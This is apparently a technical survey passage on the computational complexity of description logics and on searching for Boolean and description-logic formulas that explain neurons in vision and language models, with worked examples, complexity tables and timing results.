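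Subsumption in FL₀ is PSPACE-complete if the definitions may refer to one another in a circle. *Pushing the EL Envelope* (Baader, Brandt and Lutz, 2005) showed that it is ExpTime-complete with a general ontology, which may contain any statement C ⊑ D between two formulas. EL keeps AND but replaces ∀ with ∃, and subsumption in EL stays polynomial for all these kinds of ontology.

The difference comes from how each quantifier interacts with AND. The requirements ∀r.C and ∀r.D apply to the same successors, which must satisfy both C and D. As more statements apply, one object can accumulate many labels, and n labels can form 2ⁿ different combinations. The requirements ∃r.C and ∃r.D don't have to share a successor, so an algorithm for EL can give each its own, and one representative object per label is enough.

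### How the EL algorithm works

The algorithm in *Pushing the EL Envelope* first introduces extra labels to break the ontology into statements of four simple forms. For every label A it keeps a set S(A) of labels known to subsume A, which at the start contains only A and ⊤. For every role r it keeps a set R(r) of pairs, at first empty, where (A, B) means that every A has an r-successor in B. It then applies four rules until nothing changes:

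- If A′ is in S(A) and the ontology has A′ ⊑ B, add B to S(A).
- If A₁ and A₂ are in S(A) and the ontology has A₁ AND A₂ ⊑ B, add B to S(A).
- If A′ is in S(A) and the ontology has A′ ⊑ ∃r.B, add (A, B) to R(r).
- If (A, B) is in R(r), B′ is in S(B) and the ontology has ∃r.B′ ⊑ E, add E to S(A).

Suppose that one feature has the description ∃contains.Dog and another has ∃contains.Animal, and that the ontology contains Dog ⊑ Animal. To compare the descriptions, give them the new labels F and G and add two statements, which makes three in all:

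1. Dog ⊑ Animal
2. F ⊑ ∃contains.Dog
3. ∃contains.Animal ⊑ G

The first description is a special case of the second exactly when F ⊑ G follows.

| Step | Statement | What the algorithm adds | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog ⊑ Animal | Animal to S(Dog) | Dog is in S(Dog) |
| 2 | F ⊑ ∃contains.Dog | (F, Dog) to R(contains) | F is in S(F) |
| 3 | ∃contains.Animal ⊑ G | G to S(F) | (F, Dog) is in R(contains) and Animal is in S(Dog) |

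No rule applies after that. G is in S(F), so the answer is yes. To test the converse, one would swap the descriptions, with G ⊑ ∃contains.Animal and ∃contains.Dog ⊑ F. No rule would then add F to S(G), because the ontology does not entail that every animal is a dog.

The rules only add entries. With n labels, the sets S can hold about n² entries in total and each role can hold about n² pairs, so the algorithm stops after polynomially many steps. One run also finds every subsumption between labels in the ontology, so a researcher can place all the feature descriptions in a hierarchy at once.

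### What "or" does

In ALC, the reasoner can no longer just accumulate consequences. Consider a feature described as "something is asleep, and everything is a dog or a cat",

∃contains.Asleep AND ∀contains.(Dog OR Cat).

To check whether this is a special case of "a sleeping dog or a sleeping cat", ∃contains.(Dog AND Asleep) OR ∃contains.(Cat AND Asleep), a common method called the *tableau* searches for a counterexample, a scene that satisfies the first formula but not the second. To satisfy "some", it creates an object x that is asleep. "Every" then places three requirements on x: (Dog OR Cat) from the first formula, and (NOT Dog OR NOT Asleep) and (NOT Cat OR NOT Asleep) from the negation of the second. Each OR offers two choices, and all eight combinations contain a contradiction, so the subsumption holds. A good program immediately rules out NOT Asleep and tries only two combinations,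 but there isn't always such a shortcut.

Nesting makes the search much larger. If a formula requires two different successors at each of twenty levels, any tree-shaped counterexample has over a million objects at the bottom, and every object may have its own ORs to resolve. The program can save memory by building one branch at a time and erasing it before starting the next. Schmidt-Schauss and Smolka (1991) proved that subsumption in ALC is PSPACE-complete and that linear memory is enough to decide it.

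A general ontology makes the problem ExpTime-complete. It removes the limit on depth, since its statements apply to every object the program creates. From Dog ⊑ ∃chases.Dog, a naive program would build an endless chain of dogs. The program has to stop when a new object repeats the requirements of an earlier one, but it can go through exponentially many sets of requirements before that happens.

Baader and colleagues also found that adding only OR to EL makes subsumption under general ontologies ExpTime-complete, as it is in ALC. A single statement of the form A ⊑ B₁ OR B₂ is enough for hardness. OR on the left-hand side doesn't add complexity, because B₁ OR B₂ ⊑ A is shorthand for B₁ ⊑ A and B₂ ⊑ A.

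Some constructors let EL express OR indirectly. Suppose that every pet photo contains a dog and contains something asleep. Either one object is both, or the photo contains at least two objects. With "at least two", an EL ontology can attach a different consequence to each case, so it can simulate any OR, and subsumption becomes ExpTime-complete again. Numeric comparisons have the same effect if both directions are available. For example, if an object's area is at least 0, it must be at most 0.3 or at least 0.3, but neither option follows on its own. *Pushing the EL Envelope* shows that any numeric vocabulary with this property makes subsumption in EL ExpTime-hard. Yet subsumption still takes only polynomial time when EL is extended with all of disjointness ("no cat is a dog"), named individuals, certain chains of roles, and comparisons limited to "equal to" and "greater than" a constant,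 so the number of constructors in a language is a poor guide to how hard it is to reason in.

### The costs side by side

SROIQ is at the expressive end. It is the logic behind OWL 2 DL, the version of the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Ontology Language (OWL) that keeps reasoning decidable. SROIQ extends ALCQI with named individuals, statements about chains of roles, and a role that links everything to everything. Yevgeny Kazakov proved in 2008 that satisfiability in SROIQ is complete for N2ExpTime, which is defined like NP but with doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ, instead of polynomial time. Subsumption is in coN2ExpTime, which corresponds to coNP in the same way. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide satisfiability or subsumption for every input in first-order logic.

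| Language | Subsumption without an ontology | With a general ontology | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive conjunctions | polynomial | polynomial | Baader and colleagues, as a part of EL |
| Boolean formulas | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Brachman and Levesque |
| FL₀ | polynomial | ExpTime-complete | Brachman and Levesque; Baader and colleagues |
| EL | polynomial | polynomial | Baader and colleagues |
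| ALC | PSPACE-complete | ExpTime-complete | Schmidt-Schauss and Smolka; Baader and colleagues |
| SROIQ | at least ExpTime-hard | coN2ExpTime-complete | Kazakov |
| First-order logic | undecidable | undecidable | Church and Turing |

In each row, the ontology uses the same language as the formulas. Boolean formulas have the same complexity in both columns because a Boolean ontology only adds more conditions on the same labels. The entry for SROIQ without an ontology follows from its universal role, which links every object to every object. A formula can use this role to impose conditions on all objects, so it can contain a whole ALC ontology.

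### The case against restricted languages

Levesque and Brachman concluded from the tradeoff that a general-purpose system should always answer correctly and in polynomial time, and that its language should omit any constructor that prevents this. They reasoned that the designer can't know how urgent the system's uses will be, and some may be matters of life and death. Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, call this position the restricted language thesis and reject it, largely from experience with a system called NIKL.

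Their main complaint is that the restricted languages cannot express many of the concepts people want to define. Defining an unemployed person requires NOT, and defining a legally employable one (a citizen or a legal immigrant of employable age) requires OR. Someone is at risk of infection if in contact with a person who is infected or at risk, a definition that refers to itself. Defining the eldest member of a group requires comparing people. The user has to enter such concepts as bare labels, with no definition for the reasoner to use. NIKL let users declare that "happy" and "unhappy" were disjoint and together covered all emotional states, but it did not use the declaration when comparing definitions, and merged "unhappy" with "emotional state".

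The same difficulty arises with descriptions of features. For a feature that responds to dogs and cats, an EL ontology can introduce a label Pet with Dog ⊑ Pet and Cat ⊑ Pet, but it can't state that every pet is a dog or a cat. So even if the ontology states that dogs and cats are animals, a reasoner can't infer that pets are animals unless someone adds that too.

Doyle and Patil also object to judging a language by its worst case. They argue that most inputs are easier, that response time is only one of a user's concerns, and that a language could include a troublesome constructor for people to use sparingly. The result about a single OR statement shows that even sparing use can remove the polynomial-time guarantee, but it doesn't show that a typical ontology with a few ORs will be slow.

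Later experience supports much of this objection. Baader and colleagues recount that from the mid-1990s researchers mostly gave up on tractable description logics and built optimized reasoners for expressive ones, which took exponential time in the worst case but worked well in practice. Even FL₀ now looks more practical than it once did. *Efficient TBox Reasoning with Value Restrictions using the FL_ower reasoner* (Baader, Koopmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a dedicated program that applies the statements of an ontology as rules, and reports that it compares very well with highly optimized reasoners on a large collection of ontologies. Some of these were FL₀ parts of existing ontologies. Others were EL ontologies with ∃ replaced by ∀, which are weaker evidence about everyday use because nobody wrote them to describe anything real. The paper also notes that for some ExpTime-complete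 logics without true disjunction, methods that accumulate consequences, as the EL algorithm does, work considerably better in practice than tableaux.

But restricted languages remained in use. SNOMED CT, a large medical vocabulary, is basically an EL ontology, as Baader and Fernandez point out. EL also underlies OWL 2 EL, one of the *profiles* of OWL 2, which are sublanguages that give up expressivity for faster reasoning. OWL 2 EL leaves out OR, general negation, ∀, counting and inverse roles. OWL 2 QL is designed for queries over large databases, and OWL 2 RL for systems that apply rules. Users who need more expressivity can move to OWL 2 DL and accept slower reasoning in the worst case. So Doyle and Patil were right that one small language can't serve everyone, but some users do want the guaranteed speed that Brachman and Levesque had in mind.

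For features, the ontology probably affects reasoning time more than the formulas do. Testing whether two Boolean descriptions are equivalent is coNP-complete in general, but two descriptions with at most three labels each mention at most six labels, so a program needs to check at most 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The choice between EL and ALC affects worst-case time most when reasoning over the ontology, which may have thousands of statements.

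A researcher may also want to know why one description is a special case of another, and working this out can take longer than confirming that it is. *Explaining Description Logic Reasoning*, a talk by Borgwardt (2026), distinguishes a justification, which is a minimal set of statements from which the conclusion follows, from a proof, which shows the intermediate steps. Even when a reasoner has already produced a polynomial-sized collection of possible steps, deciding whether it contains a proof below a given size is NP-complete, although the same question about depth takes only polynomial time.

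## Searching for Boolean formulas that match a neuron

*Network Dissection*, the 2017 method for image models, describes each channel of a convolutional network with a single label. (Papers on image models usually call a channel a neuron.) Its probing dataset, Broden, has 1,197 labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colors. Most of them apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". To describe a neuron, a program enlarges its grid of activations to the size of the image, keeps the 0.5 percent of positions with the highest activations as the activation set, and computes the IoU of this set with every label. The neuron gets the label with the highest IoU and counts as a detector of that label if the IoU is above 0.04.

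That is a low bar, but people often accept the resulting labels. *Network Dissection* reports that, for neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet that people could interpret, raters found the automatic label fitting in 71 percent of cases, compared with 91 percent for labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. But the raters saw only the patches with the strongest activations, so they could not tell when a label was too broad.

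Single neurons also turned out to be sensible units to describe. When the researchers randomly rotated a layer of 256 neurons, making each new unit a mixture of the old ones, the number of distinct labels with a detector fell by 80 percent, although the layer still carried the same information. But some neurons needed more than one label, such as one in GoogLeNet that was active on both horses and dogs.

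### From labels to formulas

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaced the single label with a Boolean formula. For each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes, Mu and Andreas searched for the formula with the highest IoU among those built from a set of 1,105 labels using AND, OR and NOT.

Each formula is true or false of individual pixels rather than whole images. A pixel rarely belongs to both a dog and a sofa, so "Dog AND Sofa" is true of almost no pixels. AND is useful mainly for combining labels of different kinds, such as an object with a color or a scene. A scene label covers every pixel in the image, so "Table AND dining room" picks out the pixels of tables in dining rooms.

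For example, the best single label for neuron 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, but the IoU rises to 0.12 with three labels and 0.17 with ten. The ten-label formula joins bullrings and seven other kinds of sports ground with OR, then excludes football fields and railings. The neuron evidently responds to sports grounds in general, so the single label was misleading. Over the whole layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten, and barely improved beyond ten labels.

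Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31 percent were active for at least some unrelated things. They sorted the other 88 into three groups:

- For 50 neurons, the labels in the formula were related in meaning, such as several kinds of tower.
- For 28, the labels looked unrelated but the images had something in common. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" belongs to a neuron that detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.
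- For 10, the formula narrowed a label with NOT, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

In the second group, the formulas use OR to make up for a concept missing from the vocabulary. Such a formula can match the neuron well on the probing dataset and still predict its activations poorly on new images, because it omits every other object with vertical rails.

Some of the rise in IoU is automatic. The best score can't fall when the maximum length goes up, since all the shorter formulas remain available. When the IoU is low, adding a label with OR can also raise it easily. Suppose a formula has an IoU of 0.06 and the new label covers none of the same pixels. If the label covers i pixels in the activation set and e pixels outside it, the IoU goes up whenever i/e is more than 0.06. The label will therefore improve the score even if the neuron is inactive on 94 percent of the label's pixels. La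 Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn about this effect of length and report other measures alongside IoU. In their experiment, where most of the longer formulas used OR, going from one label to three raised the mean IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, precision from 0.15 to 0.18, and recall only from 0.14 to 0.15.

An experiment on text gives better evidence that the formulas can be informative. Mu and Andreas examined a model that judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Their labels were words, parts of speech, and degrees of overlap between the two sentences. One neuron matched "the second sentence contains *nobody*", with a few exclusions, at an IoU of 0.465. This neuron pushed the model toward the answer "contradiction". When they changed the second sentence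 from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model answered "contradiction", although the new sentence contradicts nothing in the first.

### The size of the search

With m labels, c connectives and a maximum length of n, the number of formulas that La Rosa and Gilpin count is

Σₖ₌₁ⁿ cᵏ⁻¹ · m(m − 1)…(m − k + 1).

With 1,198 labels, three connectives (AND, OR and AND NOT) and a maximum length of three, this gives the 15 billion formulas mentioned earlier.

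Their paper also gives a much larger figure, 2.8 × 10¹⁴, but it counts operations. To score a formula, a program has to compare two values at each of the d positions of an input, so the paper multiplies the number of formulas by 2d, or roughly 20,000 comparisons per formula. Even if scoring a formula took only 0.005 seconds, which La Rosa and Gilpin call optimistic, trying all 15 billion for one neuron would take about 21,000 hours, or nearly two and a half years.

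Mu and Andreas therefore used *beam search*, which keeps only a few candidates at each length:

1. Score every single label and keep the best B.
2. Join each of these to every other label with every connective, score the results, and keep the best B.
3. Repeat step 2 until the formulas reach the maximum length.

They set B to 10, and later papers mostly use 5. In La Rosa and Gilpin's experiments with 1,198 labels and a beam size of 5, this procedure scored about 54,000 formulas per neuron, or one in every 290,000 possible formulas.

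Beam search still took over an hour per neuron when La Rosa and colleagues measured it, and they found a way to skip most of the scoring. For each label in each image, their program stores the area, the overlap with the activation set, and two rectangles, one drawn around the labeled region and one that fits inside it. From these it computes an optimistic estimate of a formula's IoU. If the estimate is too low for the formula to enter the beam, the program skips the exact calculation. The average number of formulas scored fell from 39,656 to 129, and the time per neuron fell to under two minutes. Because the estimate is never below the true IoU, the program doesn't exclude any formula that belongs in the beam, and the result is the same as for ordinary beam search.

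But beam search can miss the best formula. For neuron 30 of a ResNet-18, it returned "(balcony interior OR control tower) OR dinette", which has an IoU of 0.0875. The best formula, "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", has an IoU of 0.1001. To find it, the search would have had to keep "table" or "dining room" among its five best single labels, then keep their conjunction in the next round. A label that is useful only in combination often scores badly alone, and the search can't add it back after dropping it.

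### Finding the best formula with certainty

La Rosa and Gilpin published the first algorithm for this problem that always returns the formula with the highest IoU. It rests on a distinction between two kinds of position. A position is *unique* if exactly one label covers it and *common* if several do. Let I be the number of positions that a formula covers inside the activation set A, and E the number it covers outside. With subscripts U and C for unique and common positions,

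IoU = (I_U + I_C) / (|A| + E_U + E_C).

This is the ordinary IoU with its counts split in two. The split helps because each connective has a fixed effect on unique positions. OR keeps the unique positions from both sides, so their counts can be added. AND removes them all, since a unique position has only one label. AND NOT keeps those on the left side. A program can therefore find I_U and E_U for any formula by adding stored numbers, without processing any images.

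The common positions depend on how the labels overlap, so the program computes a range. Suppose the activation set has N common positions, and the formula so far covers a of them and the next label covers b.

| Connective | Fewest positions the result can cover | Most it can cover |
|---|---|---|
| OR | the larger of a and b | a + b, but no more than N |
| AND | a + b − N, but no less than 0 | the smaller of a and b |
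| AND NOT | a − b, but no less than 0 | the smaller of a and N − b |

The same rules apply outside the activation set, where N is the number of common positions at which the neuron is inactive. The highest possible I and the lowest possible E give an upper bound on the IoU, and the lowest possible I and the highest possible E give a lower bound.

Here is one pruning step with invented numbers. A neuron is active at 100 positions, 60 of them unique and 40 common, and three of the labels have these counts:

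| Label | Active, unique | Active, common | Silent, unique | Silent, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Cat | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sky | 2 | 3 | 200 | 100 |

"Dog OR Cat" covers exactly 50 unique positions where the neuron is active and 20 where it is silent. It also covers between 20 and 30 of the common active positions and between 10 and 20 of the common silent ones. Its IoU is therefore at least (50 + 20) / (100 + 20 + 20) = 0.50 and at most (50 + 30) / (100 + 20 + 10) = 0.62. The best formula must score at least 0.50, so the program can discard any formula whose upper bound is below that, such as "Dog AND NOT Sky", which scores at most (30 + 20) / (100 + 10) = 0.45.

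The program can discard whole families of formulas in the same way. Suppose that the maximum length is two and that no label has higher counts than Dog in the two "active" columns. If Sky is joined to a second label by OR, the result covers at most 5 + 50 = 55 active positions and still covers all 300 of Sky's silent positions, so its IoU is at most 55/400 = 0.14. The limits for AND and AND NOT are even lower, at 3/100 and 5/300. No formula that begins with Sky can therefore be the best match, and with 1,198 labels, that single comparison would rule out 3 × 1,197 = 3,591 formulas.

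The full algorithm keeps a queue of partial formulas and always takes the one with the highest upper bound. The first bounds use totals over the whole dataset, which takes little compute but makes them loose. When a formula reaches the front of the queue, the program recomputes its bounds image by image to tighten them and puts it back. If the formula reaches the front again, the program extends it with every label and connective or, if it is not considering further extensions, computes its exact IoU. Whenever a new lower bound exceeds the previous best, the program deletes every formula in the queue whose upper bound is below that lower bound. Once the queue is empty, no formula can be better than the best one found, because an upper bound is never too low.

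### Was it worth finding?

La Rosa and Gilpin timed the search on 50 neurons of a ResNet-18 with three probing datasets, a maximum formula length of 3 and a beam size of 5. The last column shows beam search with their new bounds instead of the rectangles. All times are in seconds per neuron.

| Dataset | Labels | Labels overlap | Optimal search | Ordinary beam search | Beam search with the new bounds |
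|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25 | no | 0.08 | 2.77 | 0.17 |
| ADE20K | 847 | no | 90.57 | 449.94 | 11.55 |
| Broden | 1,198 | yes | 5,768 | 5,929 | 123.33 |

Without overlaps there are no common positions, so all the counts are exact and the program had to compute the full IoU of only one formula per neuron. With Broden it computed 47 on average, but it also had to estimate bounds for about 128 million candidates. The optimal search is no slower than ordinary beam search, which is impressive given how much more it covers. But at 96 minutes per neuron, a layer of 512 neurons would still take 34 days on one graphics card, compared with about 18 hours for beam search with the new bounds.

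On Broden, beam search returned a different formula from the optimal search for 9 percent of neurons in ResNet-18, 23 percent in AlexNet and 39 percent in DenseNet-161. Some of these formulas have the same IoU as the optimal one and differ only in how the labels are connected, though La Rosa and Gilpin call them suboptimal too. Excluding these ties, the shares are about 7, 23 and 28 percent.

The gains in IoU are small. Among the neurons where the two searches disagreed, the mean rose from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet, and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet, where the average formula is right at *Network Dissection*'s threshold for a detector. By comparison, going from one label to three added 0.03 across a whole ResNet layer. So for these networks, the language limits the score much more than the search does, which researchers could only learn by comparing with an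 optimal search.

Formulas with slightly different scores can still differ greatly in meaning, as they do for neuron 30. Formulas with equal scores can also differ in meaning. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" and the optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". Broden has no ball pits in dining rooms, so both formulas cover the same pixels in that dataset. The first formula implies that the neuron would not fire on a ball pit in a dining room, which nobody has tested. La Rosa and Gilpin reasonably prefer the second, but the equal IoU scores give no reason to choose it.

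### What the guarantee assumes

"Optimal" means the best among a restricted set of formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin make three assumptions, all of them already implicit in earlier work:

- The labels in a formula are distinct. "Exactly one of Red and Striped" is therefore out of reach, because it requires each label twice: "(Red AND NOT Striped) OR (Striped AND NOT Red)".
- Each step adds one label to the formula so far. This rules out "(Red AND Car) OR (Blue AND Door)", which joins two formulas of two labels each.
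- No connective makes a formula true where all its labels are false. AND, OR and AND NOT meet this condition, but a bare NOT doesn't, and neither does "if … then". Without it, the split into unique and common positions would no longer add up to the IoU.

The guarantee also depends on the labels, the threshold for the activation set and the maximum length. The number of formulas grows polynomially with the number of labels for a fixed length, but exponentially with the length. The bounds only partly reduce the search. The upper bound assumes that the best labels for each image can all be added, which is usually far too optimistic, so the search tends to go through formulas level by level.

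The optimal search becomes much slower for neurons that no formula matches well, because thousands of formulas have similar scores and few can be ruled out. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running beam search first and using the optimal search only for neurons with an IoU above 0.04. The optimal search also slows down when a dataset has few unique positions. Text is the extreme case. If the labels are words, as in Mu and Andreas's experiment, nearly every input has many labels, and almost all the counts become ranges.

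### Other activations and other labels

If better search adds so little, the low scores must have other causes. One possible cause is that the activation set contains only the top 0.5 percent of positions. La Rosa and colleagues instead used a clustering algorithm to split each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges, and searched for a formula for each range.

Mean IoU ranged from 0.09 for the highest activation range to 0.27 for the lowest. For 93 percent of the sampled ResNet neurons, the formula for the lowest range was generic, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and untrained networks produced formulas of the same kind. The lowest range and common colors both cover many pixels, so they overlap heavily whatever the neuron does. The high score therefore doesn't show that weak activations are easier to explain. IoU scores are hard to compare between activation sets of different sizes,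 and a formula for an untrained network is a useful baseline.

The middle ranges were more informative. Some neurons became more specific as activation rose. One responded to streets throughout, but in increasingly particular settings. Another neuron matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. The researchers judged that about 85 percent of neurons respond to unrelated things across all five ranges, though they describe this judgment as subjective. A formula for the top range alone can be accurate and still omit most of what a neuron responds to.

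The other candidate is the vocabulary. The search requires pixel-level annotations for each label, which, as Kopf and colleagues point out, confines the method mainly to convolutional neurons and to datasets with such annotations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removed the need for human annotators. The user writes a list of labels, and a segmentation model marks the image regions that match each one.

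On ADE20K, where human annotations exist for comparison, the scores were about the same. For the highest activations, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the model's annotations and 0.070 with the human ones. The formulas were less stable, and only 56 percent of the labels for those activations were the same with both sets of annotations. Some differences were harmless, such as "CD player" and "video player". In other cases, the neuron responded to a visual pattern that neither vocabulary had a word for, and each search returned a different substitute.

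The method is most useful when no one has annotated the relevant concepts. For a network that classifies birds, the researchers could supply labels for species, colors and body parts. In a study with 100 participants, people rated the relevance of the resulting formulas at 4.30 out of 5. Formulas based on human annotations of ordinary scenes contained labels such as "pool table" and were rated 1.51. A user can also correct the vocabulary after seeing a result. One neuron's formula consisted of "trade name", "brand name" and similar labels. After the researchers added labels for shops and shop windows, the search used them and the IoU went up. This is the same remedy as adding Animal to an ontology for EL. The drawback is that the segmentation model's errors now end up in the explanation. For example, the model often marked vertical tanks as arcade machines.

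Other methods do without locations or formulas. According to the comparison in *LINE* (2026), INVERT also builds formulas, but from one activation per image, so it needs only a list of the labels in each image. It maximizes AUC instead of IoU. AUC is the probability that an image the formula covers activates the neuron more strongly than one it doesn't. *LINE* itself uses a language model and an image generator to produce unrestricted descriptions, which, according to the paper, should capture subtler behavior.

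### Hardness without a length limit

Limiting formulas to a maximum length of three keeps the search polynomial. Without a length limit, the search is probably intractable even for conjunctions of labels and negated labels.

It is easy to find a conjunction that fits if one exists. The procedure starts with every label and every negated label, then deletes any that are false of a positive example. In the five-scene example, the two active scenes leave "Sofa AND NOT Rug AND NOT Cushion", which fits because it is false of all three silent scenes. Any other conjunction that is true of every positive example uses only some of the remaining terms, so if the full conjunction is true of a negative example, the shorter one is too.

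The method fails if even one example doesn't fit the pattern. Suppose the feature is also active on a sixth scene that contains only a rug. The deletions now leave just "NOT Cushion", which misclassifies two scenes, whereas the previous conjunction misclassifies one. To find the best conjunction, a program has to decide which examples to misclassify, and there are exponentially many ways to choose.

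*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) reviews earlier results on this problem and proves a stronger one. The earlier results show that, for any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a conjunction that is right about a share ½ + ε of the examples, even if some conjunction is right about a share 1 − ε. For example, when some conjunction is right about 99 percent of the examples, finding one that is right about 51 percent is NP-hard in the worst case, although always answering "true" or always answering "false", whichever is better, achieves at least 50 percent. Feldman and colleagues showed that the problem stays NP-hard even if the program may return a *halfspace*, which gives every label a positive or negative weight and is true when the weights of the true labels add up to at least a threshold. Every conjunction can be written as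 a halfspace, so a more expressive language for the answer doesn't make the task easier.

This result doesn't cover data that some conjunction fits perfectly, or data with random noise, where every example is equally likely to be mislabeled. Feature data generally fit neither description. Formulas of up to ten labels match a typical neuron poorly, with mean IoUs around 0.1, and the mismatches aren't random. They come from missing labels such as "vertical rails", from unrelated things that activate the same neuron, and from the coarse activation grid, which spills over the edges of objects. An algorithm that relies on errors averaging out has no guarantee on such data.

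However, the theorem is a worst-case result about agreement rather than IoU, so it doesn't prove that maximizing IoU is hard for real neurons. For a rarely active neuron, for example, a formula that is never true has high agreement but an IoU of zero. The theorem does suggest that an efficient search that works for every dataset and every formula length is unlikely to exist. La Rosa and Gilpin's optimal algorithm is compatible with this because the user fixes the maximum length in advance. With 1,198 labels, raising that maximum from three to four would multiply the number of formulas by about 3,600.

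## Fitting description-logic formulas to examples

Boolean formulas can't express where the objects in a scene are, so a feature that responds to animals on sofas needs a language with roles. Roles make the set of possible formulas infinite even with few labels, because a quantified formula can contain another one, which can contain another. It would be natural to expect the search to get harder with every new operator. Whether it does depends on the problem:

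- *Existence*: does any formula in the language fit the examples?
- *Size-bounded fitting*: does any formula of size at most k fit them?
- *Best fit*: which formula is right about the most examples?

The searches for neurons looked for the highest IoU among short formulas, so they combined best fit with a size bound. In description logics, a larger language can make it easier to decide whether a fitting formula exists and to find the best fit, but size-bounded fitting is NP-complete in all the languages from EL to ALCQI with numeric comparisons.

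### How OR can make a search easier

EL has no OR, so a single description has to cover all the positive examples. The direct product of the examples captures what they have in common, but it has one element for every way of picking one object from each example. Ten scenes with five objects each give 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, combinations. According to ten Cate and colleagues, deciding whether a fitting EL formula exists is ExpTime-complete when there is an EL ontology. Since a program can compile such an ontology into the data in polynomial time, the problem must be just as hard without one.

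In ALC, OR can join separate descriptions of the positive examples, so the bisimulation test settles existence in polynomial time. *Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics* extends the result to ALCQI with numeric comparisons. Its algorithm for ALCQ sorts all the things in the data into groups:

1. Put two things in the same group if they have the same labels.
2. Split a group if, for some role r, its members have different numbers of r-successors in some group.
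3. Repeat step 2 until no group splits.

Suppose again that someone puts a rug on the floor of p1 and leaves the dog on the sofa. At first the five scenes form one group, because they have no labels of their own, and the two dogs form another. In the first round of splitting, p1 and n1 stay together, since each contains one dog, one rug and one sofa. But the dogs separate, because one is on a sofa and the other on a rug. In the second round p1 and n1 separate too, because their dogs now belong to different groups.

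When the splitting stops, two things are in the same group exactly when no ALCQ formula is true of one and false of the other. A fitting formula therefore exists if no group contains both a positive and a negative example. If some groups do, the same procedure gives the best-fitting formula, which is true of a group if at least half of its examples are positive and false otherwise. No formula can do better, because every formula is true of all members of a group or of none. A program can also find the formula with the highest IoU by sorting the groups by their ratio of positive to negative examples, adding them to the extension one at a time, and keeping the best result.

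By contrast, Feldman and colleagues showed that finding the best-fitting conjunction of labels and negated labels is NP-hard. Fitting is easier in the larger language because its formulas can single out any combination of groups, so the program can include or exclude each group separately. In a conjunction, a label that excludes one negative example may also exclude several positive ones.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time only if it stores each repeated part of the formula once, because even the shortest fitting formula can be exponentially long when written out in full. On Hepatitis, a medical dataset, the best-fit formulas had an average size of about 53,000, which is too long to be useful as explanations. They also predicted new examples poorly.

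### Languages without both AND and OR

*SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* shows that existence is NP-hard for every language that has a quantifier but can't express both AND and OR. For a language with ∀ and no OR, the proof translates Boolean satisfiability into a fitting problem. Take the sentence

(x₁ OR x₂) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₂).

Each of the sentence's two parts becomes a positive example. A walk from the start of the example takes one step for each of the two variables, along the role r₁ for "true" or r₀ for "false". The walk ends at an element labeled F exactly when these choices make that part of the sentence true. The negative example is a single element without the label F, and both roles lead from it back to itself.

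A fitting formula is then one sequence of steps that reaches F in both positive examples, such as ∀r₀.∀r₁.F, which sets x₁ to false and x₂ to true. Finding such a sequence is as hard as satisfying the whole sentence. OR would make the task trivial, because the formula could join a different sequence for each positive example. AND doesn't help, because there is only one negative example to exclude.

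The languages with OR but no AND are dual to those with AND but no OR. If we swap AND with OR, ∃ with ∀, and positive with negative examples, and reverse every label in the data, a formula that fits becomes another that fits.

### The shortest formula

Size-bounded fitting is hard for a different reason, which is easiest to see with conjunctions of labels. A *hitting set* for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. Deciding whether one with at most k members exists is NP-complete. To reduce this problem to fitting, we treat each member as a label. We create one positive scene that has every label and, for each set in the collection, a negative scene that lacks only the labels in that set. A conjunction fits these scenes exactly when its labels form a hitting set, so the shortest fitting conjunction gives the smallest hitting set.

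This construction needs many negative examples. *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* proves that, in any language with a quantifier, one positive and one negative example are enough to make the problem NP-complete, even with only one label and two roles. The proof encodes the collection as a set of routes. For the sets {1, 3} and {2, 4}, it works as follows:

- The negative example leads along role r to the start of two chains, one for each set. A chain has four r-steps, one for each number, and ends at a thing with the label A.
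- Some steps have a detour, which reaches the same place by two s-steps. The chain for {1, 3} has detours at 2 and 4, and the chain for {2, 4} has them at 1 and 3.
- The positive example leads to copies of both chains and to a third chain with detours at all four numbers.

A formula can describe a route to A that takes either the direct step or the detour at each number. The positive example always has the route because of its third chain. The negative example lacks the route only if both of its chains are missing a detour that the route takes, and this happens exactly when the numbers with detours form a hitting set. Detours at 1 and 2 give

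∃r.∃s.∃s.∃s.∃s.∃r.∃r.A,

which has size 8. No single number hits both sets, so no shorter formula fits. With n numbers, a hitting set of k members corresponds to a formula of size n + k + 2.

A fitting formula for these examples is easy to find, because a route with every detour always fits. The shortest one is hard to find, even in a richer language. AND and OR don't help when there is only one example of each kind. Past the starting points, everything has exactly one successor per role, so ∀ and ∃ mean the same. This holds even where a detour is missing, because s then leads to a dead end that loops back to itself. To prevent counting or inverse roles from allowing a shorter formula, *Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics* replaces each thing with so many identical copies that no formula within the size limit can exploit their number.

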